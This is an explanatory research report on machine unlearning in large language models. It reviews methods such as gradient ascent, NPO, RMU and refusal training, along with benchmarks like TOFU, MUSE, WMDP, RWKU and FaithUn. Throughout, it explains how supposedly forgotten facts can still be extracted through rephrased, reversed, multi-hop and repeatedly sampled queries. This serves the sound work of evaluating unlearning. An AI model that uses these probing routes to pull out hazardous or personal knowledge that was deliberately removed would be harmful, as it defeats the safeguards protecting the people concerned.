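# Testing whether unlearned facts remain reachable through reversed, rephrased and multi-hop questions

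## Unlearning and how forgetting is usually tested

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the instructions it runs under, so that it no longer has or shows some chosen piece of knowledge. This report covers large language models, which learn many facts while being trained to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in very large collections of text. A fact usually depends on many of the model's billions of numerical weights, so a developer cannot look up a single entry and delete it.

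People want models to forget personal data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, and text scraped from the web contains plenty of it. On copyright, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) mentions AI assistants that could help someone past the bottlenecks in developing a biological weapon, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of hazardous knowledge.

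A clean way to make a model forget a fact is to remove the text containing it from the training data and retrain from scratch. Lee and colleagues consider this too costly to be practical, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. Under the GDPR's 30-day limit, two requests made 31 days apart would require retraining twice. The text can also be hard to find, because one fact may come from many training passages, as Jin and colleagues point out, and outsiders can't access the training data of most open models. These problems have led to interest in altering the trained model instead. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* as an alternative to privacy methods that require retraining.

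### Facts, forget sets and the reference model

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (The Shining, author, Stephen King). A direct query gives the subject and relation and asks for the object, as in "Who is the author of The Shining?" Triples that share entities form a network called a knowledge graph. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) use a knowledge graph to represent the facts a model should forget and those it should keep.

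The forget set holds examples of the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set holds examples of the knowledge to be kept. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses "under-forgetting" for cases where some query still elicits the target knowledge, and "over-forgetting" for cases where unrelated knowledge is lost too. How much should be forgotten depends on the request. A model that forgets one other fact about Stephen King should still know that he wrote *Misery*, but a model that forgets King as a person should not. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) calls these instance-level and entity-level unlearning, and its benchmark covers only the second.

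The usual standard of success is a retrained reference model, one that trained without the forget set. For any measurement m and any body of text D, the aim is

m(unlearned model, D) ≈ m(reference model, D).

The target for an unlearned model is the reference model's score, which can be well above zero. On the news portion of MUSE, the reference model never saw the articles to be forgotten but still scores 33.1 out of 100 on questions about them, presumably because some answers are guessable and partly correct wording earns credit. TOFU and MUSE can use a reference model because they add the knowledge themselves through fine-tuning (brief further training on a small dataset), and then fine-tune a second copy on the retain set alone. For facts learned in the original training, such as those about Stephen King, a reference model would have to be trained from scratch on data that omits them,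 which is impractical for a large model.

### How the common methods work

Ordinary training lowers a loss, the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer y after the question x. Gradient ascent, the method of Jang and colleagues, raises that loss on the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimise, with E for the average over the forget set, it is

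L(gradient ascent) = E[ log p(y | x) ].

The logarithm of the answer's probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training keeps distorting the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Jang and colleagues saw little or no damage in larger models. But when Singh, Müller and colleagues later ran a test on niche historical facts in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), accuracy fell to zero on both the forget set and the retain set. A common fix, gradient difference, adds the ordinary loss on the retain set.

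Negative preference optimization, or NPO, comes from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which presents it as a drop-in fix for gradient ascent. Preference training normally shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half and fills it with the answers to be forgotten. With p₀ for the probability under the original model and β for a positive constant,

L(NPO) = (2/β) · E[ log( 1 + ( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) )^β ) ].

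This loss cannot drop below zero, and its gradient weakens as an answer's probability falls. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r/(1 + r), where r = (p/p₀)^β. The multiplier starts at 1 and goes to zero as p does. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the loss behaves like gradient ascent as β approaches zero. At β = 0.1, the setting in MUSE, the multiplier falls slowly and is still about 0.77 after a hundredfold drop in an answer's probability.

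RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, changes a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. It edits a layer so that text from the forget set pushes these numbers in a random direction. Later layers then receive little usable information about the topic.

Refusal training fine-tunes the model on the forget set with the answers replaced by a reply such as "I do not know the answer". Maini and colleagues used a hundred variants of that reply and added the ordinary loss on the retain set.

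With in-context unlearning, the operator puts an instruction before the user's question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Dahal and colleagues give the example "You do not know the answer to this question. Respond with a refusal." Maini and colleagues regard this as prompt engineering that gives no real privacy in the sense of the right to be forgotten.

### What the four benchmarks ask

Four benchmarks from 2024 shaped how the field measures all this.

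| Benchmark | What should go | What it asks | Main forget score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU (Maini and colleagues) | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | 20 questions per author | Statistical comparison with a reference model |
| MUSE (Lee and colleagues) | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter books | Passages to continue, and questions about their content | Word overlap, plus a test for traces of the training data |
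| WMDP (Li and colleagues) | Hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | Multiple-choice questions by experts | Accuracy |
| RWKU (Jin and colleagues) | Any of 200 famous people | 13,131 blanks, questions and adversarial prompts | Word overlap |

TOFU uses fictional authors generated by GPT-4, so a model can have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. Maini and colleagues wanted to imitate a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, because they doubted that forgetting a global celebrity has a clear meaning. Their forget score starts from a truth ratio. For each question, they average the probabilities the model gives to five false answers (adjusted for length) and divide by the probability of a paraphrase of the true answer. If the true answer is that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, a false one might be that she writes romance. A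 low ratio means the model still favours the true answer.

They then compare the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the "forget quality". A p-value below 0.05 means the two models are distinguishable and the unlearning has failed.

None of the four original baselines passed on the smallest task, even after ten rounds of training. On the larger tasks some reached a high forget quality, but the models became unusable and produced gibberish. By June 2024 *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) had reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the smallest task. This is a real improvement on the baselines, but a high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and the test used only 40 questions, 20 for each of two authors. TOFU is still popular,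 and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed.

MUSE, by Lee and colleagues, sets out six criteria for unlearning. Three concern the data owner, who wants the model not to reproduce the text, answer questions about it or reveal that it trained on it. The other three concern the operator, who wants the model to stay useful and the unlearning method to handle large forget sets and repeated requests. The first two scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two strings share in the same order. The third uses a membership inference test, which tries to tell forgotten text from text the model never saw. The score compares the test's success rate on the unlearned model with its success rate on the reference model.

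Gradient ascent and NPO on their own reduced both memorisation scores on the news articles to zero, along with the retain score. With a retain-set loss added to NPO, the model stopped reciting the articles but could still answer questions about them. Its verbatim reproduction score fell from 58.4 to 1.2, well below the reference model's 20.8, while its question-answering score fell only from 63.9 to 54.6, against 33.1 for the reference model.

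*The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of creating the WMDP questions at more than $200,000. Unlearning uses domain papers and documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. A good result is low accuracy on WMDP with unchanged accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The benchmark is still in use. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported a method that beats RMU on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. These results only measure how well a model picks from listed options, and a person might try to get the knowledge out in other ways.

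In **RWKU**, the unlearning method receives only a person's name and a short description, with no forget set or retain set. Jin and colleagues had the model write its own text about the person and used that as the forget set. They kept only test queries that Llama-3 8B answered correctly before unlearning, and scored replies by ROUGE-L. The table below shows some of their results for that model, averaged over 100 people forgotten one at a time. Lower is better in the first three columns of scores. The last column covers questions about related matters the model should still know, such as who plays Jack Torrance in the film of The Shining.

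| Method | Fill-in-the-blank | Questions | Adversarial | Neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| In-context instruction | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 73.6 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 69.9 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 45.6 |

Refusal training appears effective when the model is tested only with questions. When the same model has to fill in a gap in a sentence, it scores 72.7, not far below its original score. The in-context instruction worked best on this model but had almost no effect on Phi-3, a smaller one. Jin and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well the two models follow instructions.

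Later work has criticised the scoring. ROUGE-L does not measure meaning. If the expected answer is "Stephen King", the reply "Stephen King did not write it" contains every expected word and gets full recall. Singh and colleagues found that the measure agrees poorly with human judgement and replaced it with a second language model as judge. They also object that many TOFU questions are yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right half the time by chance. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) relies on judge-based scores and keeps RWKU's own scores mainly for comparison with older results.

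RWKU's nine types of adversarial prompt already included reversed queries, whose answer is the person to be forgotten, and synonym queries, which swap in an alias or abbreviation. Peleg and colleagues object that these variants "are not grounded in specific facts". For example, one RWKU adversarial prompt asks who wrote both Misery and The Shining, and a model that has lost one of those facts can still answer from the other. A correct answer shows that the model retains something about King, but not which triple. Dahal and colleagues similarly criticise RWKU for consisting of flat pairs of prompts and responses, with no clear boundary around the concept to be forgotten.

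### Failing the direct query and keeping the fact

Suppose an operator unlearns the fact (The Shining, author, Stephen King) by training a model on the question "Who is the author of The Shining?" When tested with the same question, the model replies that it does not know. But it may still answer "Stephen King" when asked for the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, as Shah and colleagues illustrate.

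This is unsurprising given the loss functions. The gradient ascent and NPO losses include p(y | x) only for questions x in the forget set. Training can lower these losses by weakening the link between that wording and King's name, and other wordings are affected only through shared weights. Refusal training teaches the model a new reply to the question, but its loss has no term that targets the underlying fact. An in-context instruction doesn't change the weights, so the fact is still there.

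A fact is suppressed if the model has stopped stating it, and removed if nothing is left in the model from which it could be recovered. Residual knowledge is knowledge that survives in any recoverable form. A model can fail a direct query in either case. Maini and colleagues had already described an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's reply becomes wrong while the probability of the right answer stays the same. To distinguish suppression from removal, testers need to try to reach the fact another way, such as by asking a reversed question, asking a multi-hop question like the one through Jack Torrance, or training the model a little further to see whether the answer returns.

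A correct answer to an indirect question can also be a guess, so it does not prove that the model retained the fact. When asked for the author of a famous American horror novel from 1977, a model that never learned who wrote The Shining may still say Stephen King, because he is the best guess.

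## Which questions a forgotten fact should no longer answer

People can ask about one fact in several ways, and a tester has to decide which questions an unlearned model should fail to answer. The table lists the main kinds of question for the fact (The Shining, author, Stephen King), assuming the developer wants the model to forget only this triple.

| Kind of query | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
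| Direct | Who is the author of The Shining? | Stephen King |
| Paraphrased: same subject and relation, new wording | Which novelist wrote The Shining? | Stephen King |
| Aliased: another name for one of the entities | What is the full name of the author of The Shining? | Stephen Edwin King |
| Inverse: gives the object, asks for the subject | Which books did Stephen King write? | A list that includes The Shining |
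| Composed, ending at the forgotten answer | Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance? | Stephen King |
| Composed, passing through the forgotten answer | Where was the author of The Shining born? | Portland, Maine |

A question can also refer to its subject by an alias. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) changes "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" to "Who is the son of Charles Philip Arthur George?"

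The two kinds of composed query use the forgotten fact at different steps. To answer the question about Jack Torrance, a model has to link the character to The Shining, the bridge entity, and then link the book to King, whose name is the reply. To answer the question about the birthplace, the model has to recall the author first and then where he was born, so King is the bridge entity and his name appears in neither the question nor the reply. A filter that blocks the words "Stephen King" would stop the reply about Jack Torrance but let "Portland, Maine" through. A model that has forgotten only this triple should still be able to answer "Where was Stephen King born?"

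Researchers tend to use "multi-hop" both for questions whose answer is the forgotten fact and for questions that only use that fact as a step towards the answer, although the two test different things. The composed queries of Shah and colleagues are of the first kind, as are the indirect questions of Peleg and colleagues, such as "After how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?" Wang and colleagues use the second kind, such as "When is Prince Charles' son's birthday?" If a model is asked where the person who wrote The Shining was born and replies "Portland, Maine", this suggests that it still knows who wrote the book, but the reply doesn't give the user the name.

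*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such routes as rules of logic. An alias relies on identity (if x = y, whatever is true of x is true of y), and a chain relies on transitivity (if A leads to B and B leads to C, then A leads to C). The paper's benchmark has four more patterns, including elimination, where the model rules out every other candidate.

### "Direct" depends on the target

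If the developer wants the model to forget Stephen King as a person, a direct query names King and asks for something about him, such as his spouse. "Who wrote The Shining?" is an inverse query because it gives a fact about him and asks who he is.

Peleg and colleagues define direction this way, relative to a topic. For the Challenger disaster, "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" is direct and "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" is reversed. Shah and colleagues also take a person as the target, but they count "Who wrote The Shining?" as an ordinary single-hop query. A low single-hop score from Shah and colleagues may therefore measure much the same thing as a low reverse score from Peleg and colleagues.

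To interpret such scores, readers need to know which questions the forget set contained. Peleg and colleagues train on both direct and reverse questions, so the reverse questions in their test are new only in wording. Their test also includes indirect questions, a type not used during unlearning.

### Two standards of success

The previous section described the aim of matching a retrained reference model on chosen measurements. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, repeat a stricter definition from 2021 that compares the weights themselves. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. For every set R of possible weights, the definition requires

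Pr[ A(D without S) ∈ R ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R ] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearned model has exactly the same distribution as the retrained one. Larger values permit larger differences.

The other standard is that no query should bring the fact out. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, write it as

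Pr[ y ∈ Y(k) | x ] ≤ ε for any query x,

where k is the fact to be forgotten, y is the model's reply and Y(k) is the set of replies that reveal k. They also require the model's other capabilities to stay about the same.

A model can meet the reference standard and still fail this one. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence saying that King wrote The Shining and retrains from scratch. Other sentences in the training data may still say that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of The Shining and that King created Jack Torrance. The retrained model could combine these facts to name King when asked who wrote the book, even though it meets the reference standard by definition because it is the reference model.

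Wang and colleagues tested a reference model, a version of Llama 2 7B trained on TOFU's invented authors with 5% of the questions left out. On the missing questions, it gave the correct answers an average length-adjusted probability of 14.6%, and its replies scored 39.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. When the questions were rephrased, the figures were 12.3% and 35.8. As with MUSE, a model that never saw the answers scores well above zero, here partly because TOFU answers repeat much of the question's wording.

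Conversely, a system could hide a fact from every query and still not match a retrained model. Kim and colleagues' method, CURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small module that checks draft replies for forgotten facts and rewrites any that contain one. If the module caught every leak, no query would reveal the fact to someone who sees only the final replies, but the original weights would still contain it.

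Papers sometimes conflate the two standards. Shah and colleagues require the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the forget set, and then say that it should fail to answer "Who wrote The Shining?" The second requirement follows from the first only if the retrained model would also fail to answer.

Triantafillou and colleagues trace part of this confusion to two different goals. They use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, the forget set S, so that the model matches one retrained without S. They keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that S only samples. The model should then match one retrained without S_full, the set of all training examples that express the concept.

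The two goals can require very different changes. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model trained on it gets it right, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. Thousands of web pages say who wrote The Shining, so any one of them would probably have a score near zero. Untraining that page would leave the model almost unchanged, and it would still name King. Unlearning the fact means matching a model that saw none of those pages. If S_full also includes passages that only imply the fact, the reference model has less to infer it from, and the two standards differ less. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that in practice a developer may be unable to list all of S_full.

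Matching a reference model also has theoretical problems. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. They show that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require very different models once the same examples are removed. For example, a simple classifier might store only the data point at the boundary between two classes. If that point is deleted, the correct new boundary depends on the next point along, which the classifier did not store.

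*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the order of earlier training also affects how deeply a model forgets. Of six training sequences compared, four led to superficial forgetting, where only the targeted wording of a response became less likely, and two led to deep forgetting, where an equivalent wording also became less likely.

The "any query" standard needs no reference model, but nobody can test every query, so a tester can show that a model fails but never fully confirm that it passes. The standard is also too strict if read literally, because a model that guesses at random among three options will be right a third of the time, and a query can contain the answer. Any practical version needs a limited set of queries and an allowance for chance. Peleg and colleagues use a limited set, counting a fact as forgotten only if none of the queries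 written for it reveals the answer.

### The argument for indirect queries

The case for including indirect queries in the test has four premises.

1. Someone who asks for a fact to be forgotten wants people to be unable to get it from the model, however they ask.
2. People often ask about facts indirectly.
3. A model that answers an indirect query correctly has probably used the fact.
4. A model can fail the direct query and still answer indirect ones.

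If all four are true, a test made up of direct queries can pass a model that still gives the fact away.

Shah and colleagues defend the first premise by saying that users and regulators care whether the content is accessible, and that success on one phrasing isn't enough. This argument fits hazardous knowledge well, but it fits less well when a person wants the influence of one document removed and the same fact appears in many others. Indirect queries are still useful in that case, but the target is the reference model's score.

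Shah and colleagues illustrate the second premise with a user who asks who wrote the book with Katniss Everdeen as its main character, without naming The Hunger Games. The fourth premise is empirical, and Kim and colleagues tested it on TOFU. One of their indirect queries asks about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books" instead of naming the author. Compared with the original model, RMU reduced leakage under indirect queries by only 6.7%. ECO, which detects sensitive questions and perturbs the prompt, reduced it by 11.2%, and CURE by 69.2%.

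One objection to indirect tests is that a method can pass them by erasing too much. A developer could stop the model answering the question about Jack Torrance by making it forget who he is. Peleg and colleagues observed this kind of loss when they asked Llama 3.2 3B questions about the space shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with the disaster. The model answered 44% of them before unlearning, but 0% after unlearning with an older dataset for four of the six methods.

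A good test should also check the neighbouring facts. To pass the Jack Torrance query, the model must stop naming King, and a separate query can check that it still knows the protagonist of The Shining. Peleg and colleagues also show that much of the loss comes from the training data. With their own data, which includes neighbouring questions the model should still answer, no test query could reach any of the 25 Challenger facts after unlearning with their method, and average accuracy on retained questions fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. That result is for one topic and one small model.

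Qian and colleagues found a harsher trade-off on questions from MQuAKE, a dataset of Wikidata facts. PALU, which removed the facts most effectively, roughly halved Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning benchmark. RMU kept 99.2% of the score but did not remove the facts effectively. The objection is therefore serious for current methods, but it is not a reason to leave indirect queries out of the test.

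The third premise is the weakest, since a correct answer may be a guess. Questions that use the forgotten answer as an intermediate step are especially easy to guess, because they often ask for a country, a language or a currency, and a few answers are very common.

Shah and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning. This removes questions that were already too hard, but keeps those the model answered with a lucky or educated guess. Qian and colleagues have a language model reject questions with more than one valid answer, such as "Name a country associated with this person". Their filter accepts "In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship?", although a French-sounding name makes Europe an easy guess. A better control is a reference model that never learned the fact. If it scores the same as the unlearned model, the unlearned model's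 correct answers are not evidence of residual knowledge. Without a reference model, testers can choose facts with unusual answers, so that an educated guess would be wrong.

A reversed question with many correct answers is a poor test of whether a model has forgotten a fact. Suppose the fact is that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*. King has written dozens of books, so a model can correctly answer "Which book did Stephen King write?" with "Misery" without using that fact, and a model that still knows the fact may happen to name another book. Adding detail can narrow the question to one book, but it can also let the model answer without the forgotten fact. For example, "Which Stephen King novel is set in the Overlook Hotel?" has one answer, which the model can find from the hotel alone.

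Inverse queries work best when only one subject matches the object. "Who is the father of Prince William?" has one answer, while the direct query in Wang and colleagues' example, "Who is the son of Prince Charles?", has two. When a question has several correct answers, as with an author's books, a tester can instead compare the probabilities that the unlearned model and a reference model assign to one of them, such as The Shining.

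### FaithUn

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, turned these ideas into a benchmark, which they presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. They treat each question as requiring a set of triples. "Which continent is Tom Cruise's country in?" requires (Tom Cruise, country, U.S.A.) and (U.S.A., continent, North America). Let F be the set of forgotten triples and T(q) the set that question q requires. For questions outside the forget set that the model could answer before, unlearning is "superficial" if either of these happens:

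- F and T(q) overlap, and the model still answers q correctly.
- F and T(q) do not overlap, and the model no longer answers q correctly.

This definition covers both under-forgetting and over-forgetting. It is close to the "any query" standard and makes no comparison with a reference model, so a correct guess counts as a failure to forget. It also requires the model to keep every fact outside F, even if the forgotten triple follows from those facts. Work on deep unlearning, such as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), would also remove some of those supporting facts.

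Yang and colleagues built the FaithUn benchmark from 200 famous people and 19 relations in Wikidata, a public database of triples, and had GPT-4o mini write the questions. It has 664 base questions, each with three paraphrases, and 1,714 multi-hop questions, all of which pass through the base question's answer. For example, if the base question is who Hillary Clinton's father is, a multi-hop question is what his country of citizenship is. FaithUn has no inverse queries.

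The remaining 4,671 are same-answer questions, which the model should still get right. If the model has to forget that Tom Cruise is a US citizen, a same-answer question asks for Andy Warhol's citizenship. These questions detect what Yang and colleagues call shortcut unlearning, where a method makes an answer less likely in every context.

In the main experiment, the forget set was 5% of the base questions, or about 33 questions. The researchers unlearned these as plain questions, then tested the model on them with three answer options. They stopped each method once accuracy on the forget set fell to 33%, the level of random guessing, so that they could compare the methods' side effects at a similar level of direct forgetting.

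They also proposed KLUE, a method that changes only the 5% of neurons in certain layers that contribute most to the answer. To avoid choosing neurons that promote the answer word in any context, it subtracts each neuron's average contribution when the same answer follows unrelated questions.

The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B, in per cent. Yang and colleagues' multi-hop score is the average of the error rate on multi-hop questions about forgotten facts and the accuracy on multi-hop questions about other facts. A method that leaves accuracy the same in both groups scores 50, however much the model forgets. The last column shows accuracy on other facts minus accuracy on forgotten facts, which is twice the score minus 100, and a large positive gap is good.

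| Method | Paraphrases of forgotten questions (lower is better) | Other base questions | Same-answer questions | Multi-hop score | Multi-hop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 | 48.7 | −2.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.0 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 48.3 | −3.3 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 34.0 | 77.6 | 66.5 | 53.2 | 6.4 |
| NPO | 38.7 | 60.8 | 52.8 | 49.5 | −1.0 |
| RMU | 46.1 | 79.0 | 67.7 | 53.1 | 6.1 |
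| KLUE | 36.7 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 58.2 | 16.3 |

When a method reduced accuracy on the base questions to chance, accuracy on most paraphrases also fell close to chance. Gradient ascent did this by damaging answers everywhere, and accuracy on same-answer questions fell almost to chance.

The multi-hop results are much weaker. After gradient ascent or NPO, the model did no worse on chains through forgotten facts than on other chains. KLUE produced a gap of 16 points between the two on this model and 21 on the larger Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 3.2 3B its gap was only 8 points, the same as for a preference method that trains the model to refuse. On three-hop questions, such as one about the highest point on the continent where Barack Obama holds citizenship, every tested method, including KLUE, scored just under 50, which means none forgot those chains selectively.

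Some of the surviving multi-hop answers are probably guesses. The options for the citizenship of Hillary Clinton's father are the United States, Spain and Vatican City. A model that has lost her father's name can still infer the right answer from the fact that Clinton is American. Yang and colleagues had people check 800 questions and found no errors, but the answer to a well-formed question can still be easy to guess.

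After a model had unlearned Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, Yang and colleagues asked it which currency her country uses. Gradient ascent with a retain loss left the probability of "United States dollar" at 0.58, and KLUE lowered it to 0.22. Yang and colleagues count KLUE's result as the success. But 0.22 is below the one in three that random guessing would give, and a model that had never learned her citizenship would probably still favour the dollar for a famous American-sounding name. Judged against such a model, KLUE may have lowered the probability too far.

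## Rephrased questions, other names and other languages

On Yang and colleagues' FaithUn benchmark, forgetting mostly carried over to paraphrased questions, but these were all multiple-choice and in one language. Other researchers have recovered more of the forgotten knowledge by asking open-ended questions, sampling many answers to the same question or switching languages.

### Why a few phrasings may not be enough

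Gradient ascent and NPO directly target only the wordings of questions and answers in the forget set. The probabilities of all possible replies to a question add up to one, so if training lowers the probability of "The author of The Shining is Stephen King", the combined probability of all other replies must rise. Those replies include "Stephen King wrote it".

A model's recall of a fact can also depend on the wording it was trained on. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on facts about invented people, such as "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father." When trained on one wording per fact, the model gave the correct keyword an average probability of 0.95 in that wording but only 0.47 in a new one. With three wordings per fact, the probability in a new wording rose to 0.68. If the model stores a fact partly as a particular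 string of words, an unlearning update on one string may affect only part of what is stored.

In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) unlearned facts about 250 real people, landmarks, films and other entities from Qwen3-VL-8B, and had GPT-4o paraphrase each of 11,906 test questions. NPO lowered accuracy on the original questions from 85.1% to 49.8%, and on the paraphrases from 82.0% to 55.6%. About three quarters of the drop carried over to the paraphrases, and the share was between 74% and 80% for every method they tried. The paraphrases reveal some extra knowledge, but the larger problem here is that the model still answered half of the original questions correctly after NPO.

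### Text that builds on the forgotten text

Sometimes the forget set is only a sample of what the model should forget. A publisher who wants a model to forget a novel may also expect it to get worse at predicting fan fiction based on that novel. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual unlearning scores on a forget set agree with those on related text.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and their fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one novel released after the model's original training. They scored the fan fiction with Min-K%, a membership inference test based on the least likely tokens in a sentence. Sentences whose hidden states were further from those of the novel looked less forgotten. This result is hard to interpret because the fan fiction was in the fine-tuning data but not in the forget set, so a reference model retrained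 without the novel would still have seen it.

For the main experiment, they generated new test sentences automatically. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and kept fluent sentences that became more likely as a result, on the reasoning that such sentences contain something a model learns from that text. They also required the sentences' hidden states to be far from those of the forget set. They then compared seven unlearning scores on the two sets of sentences, using

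d = (mean score on new sentences − mean score on forget set) / pooled standard deviation,

where a higher score means less forgetting. With three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods (NPO and RMU), this gave 126 comparisons. The gap was larger than 0.5 in either direction in 77 of them, or 61.1%. These included 38 of 42 comparisons for the novel, 22 of 42 for biology papers related to WMDP, and 17 of 42 for toxic online comments. In 68 of the 77, the new sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set.

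These results are good evidence that a score on the forget set can't replace a score on related text. They are weaker evidence that knowledge of the novel survived, because there was no retrained reference model. A model never trained on the novel might also assign a high probability to a fluent fantasy sentence. The gaps grew when Jia and colleagues required the new sentences to be more distant from the forget set, but this could mean that the more distant sentences contained less of the novel. They checked the topics of the new sentences in two ways. A method based on word counts placed 87% of the sentences in the novel's five largest topics, while one based on a language model's representations left 63% outside every topic.

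Jia and colleagues accept that their test can show that a score is unreliable, but not that it is reliable. They also consider it unsuitable when the aim is to delete exact records, such as someone's personal data.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the likeliest next token. Deployed systems often sample instead, so the same question can get different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what happens when someone asks a question k times and keeps the most revealing answer:

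leak@k = E[ max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k) ],

where S_j is a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer appears in reply j. If each reply either leaks the answer or doesn't, and leaks with probability q independently of the others, the formula becomes

leak@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose an unlearned model names Stephen King in 1% of its replies to "Who is the author of The Shining?" and its likeliest reply is a refusal. A greedy test would find no leak. With sampling, the chance of at least one leak is:

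| Number of replies, k | Calculation | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.99^10 | 9.6% |
| 64 | 1 − 0.99^64 | 47.4% |
| 128 | 1 − 0.99^128 | 72.4% |

A benchmark's score is an average over questions, so it matters how the leaks are spread across them. If ten questions each leak 1% of the time, about seven will leak at least once in 128 replies to each. If one question leaks 10% of the time and the other nine never do, the average rate is the same, but only one question will leak.

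Reisizadeh and colleagues estimated leak@k by generating n = 200 replies per question. If c of them leak, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k replies that contain at least one leak. Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n.

They tested Llama 3.2 1B after it had unlearned 20 of TOFU's invented authors. A second model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer. The table shows results for unrestricted sampling.

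| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The NPO row is less alarming when compared with the reference model, which still scores 0.622 at k = 128 because a model can guess many answers in that many attempts. For example, one question from MUSE's news articles is which bus route number will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. A reference model that had not seen the article produced the correct answer, 669, in one of 64 replies. NPO's excess over the reference model on TOFU, about 0.12 at k = 128, is therefore better evidence of residual knowledge than its raw score. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the reference model.

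Individual questions can still show a clear difference. One TOFU question asks what field Ji-Yeon Park's books focus on, and the correct answer is leadership. The most revealing of the reference model's 128 replies gave psychology, while at least one of the NPO model's replies mentioned leadership.

Leakage depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens, and top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. On TOFU, leakage stayed nearly flat as k grew when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but rose when p was 1.0. Reisizadeh and colleagues' explanation is that greedy decoding never picks the first revealing token, but sampling occasionally does, and the model then completes the rest of the answer with high confidence. An operator could reduce leaks by setting p low, but this would only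 suppress the fact, and anyone with the weights could change the setting.

RULE, their own method, samples the model's replies during unlearning and adds the ones that leak to the forget set. They argue that paraphrases written by another model may miss the replies the target model tends to give. RULE nearly eliminated leaks on TOFU, and the model answered retained questions slightly better than before unlearning. It helped less on MUSE's news articles, where its score at k = 128 was still 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO. RULE's score on TOFU is also far below the reference model's, so it meets the "any query" standard much better than it matches a retrained model.

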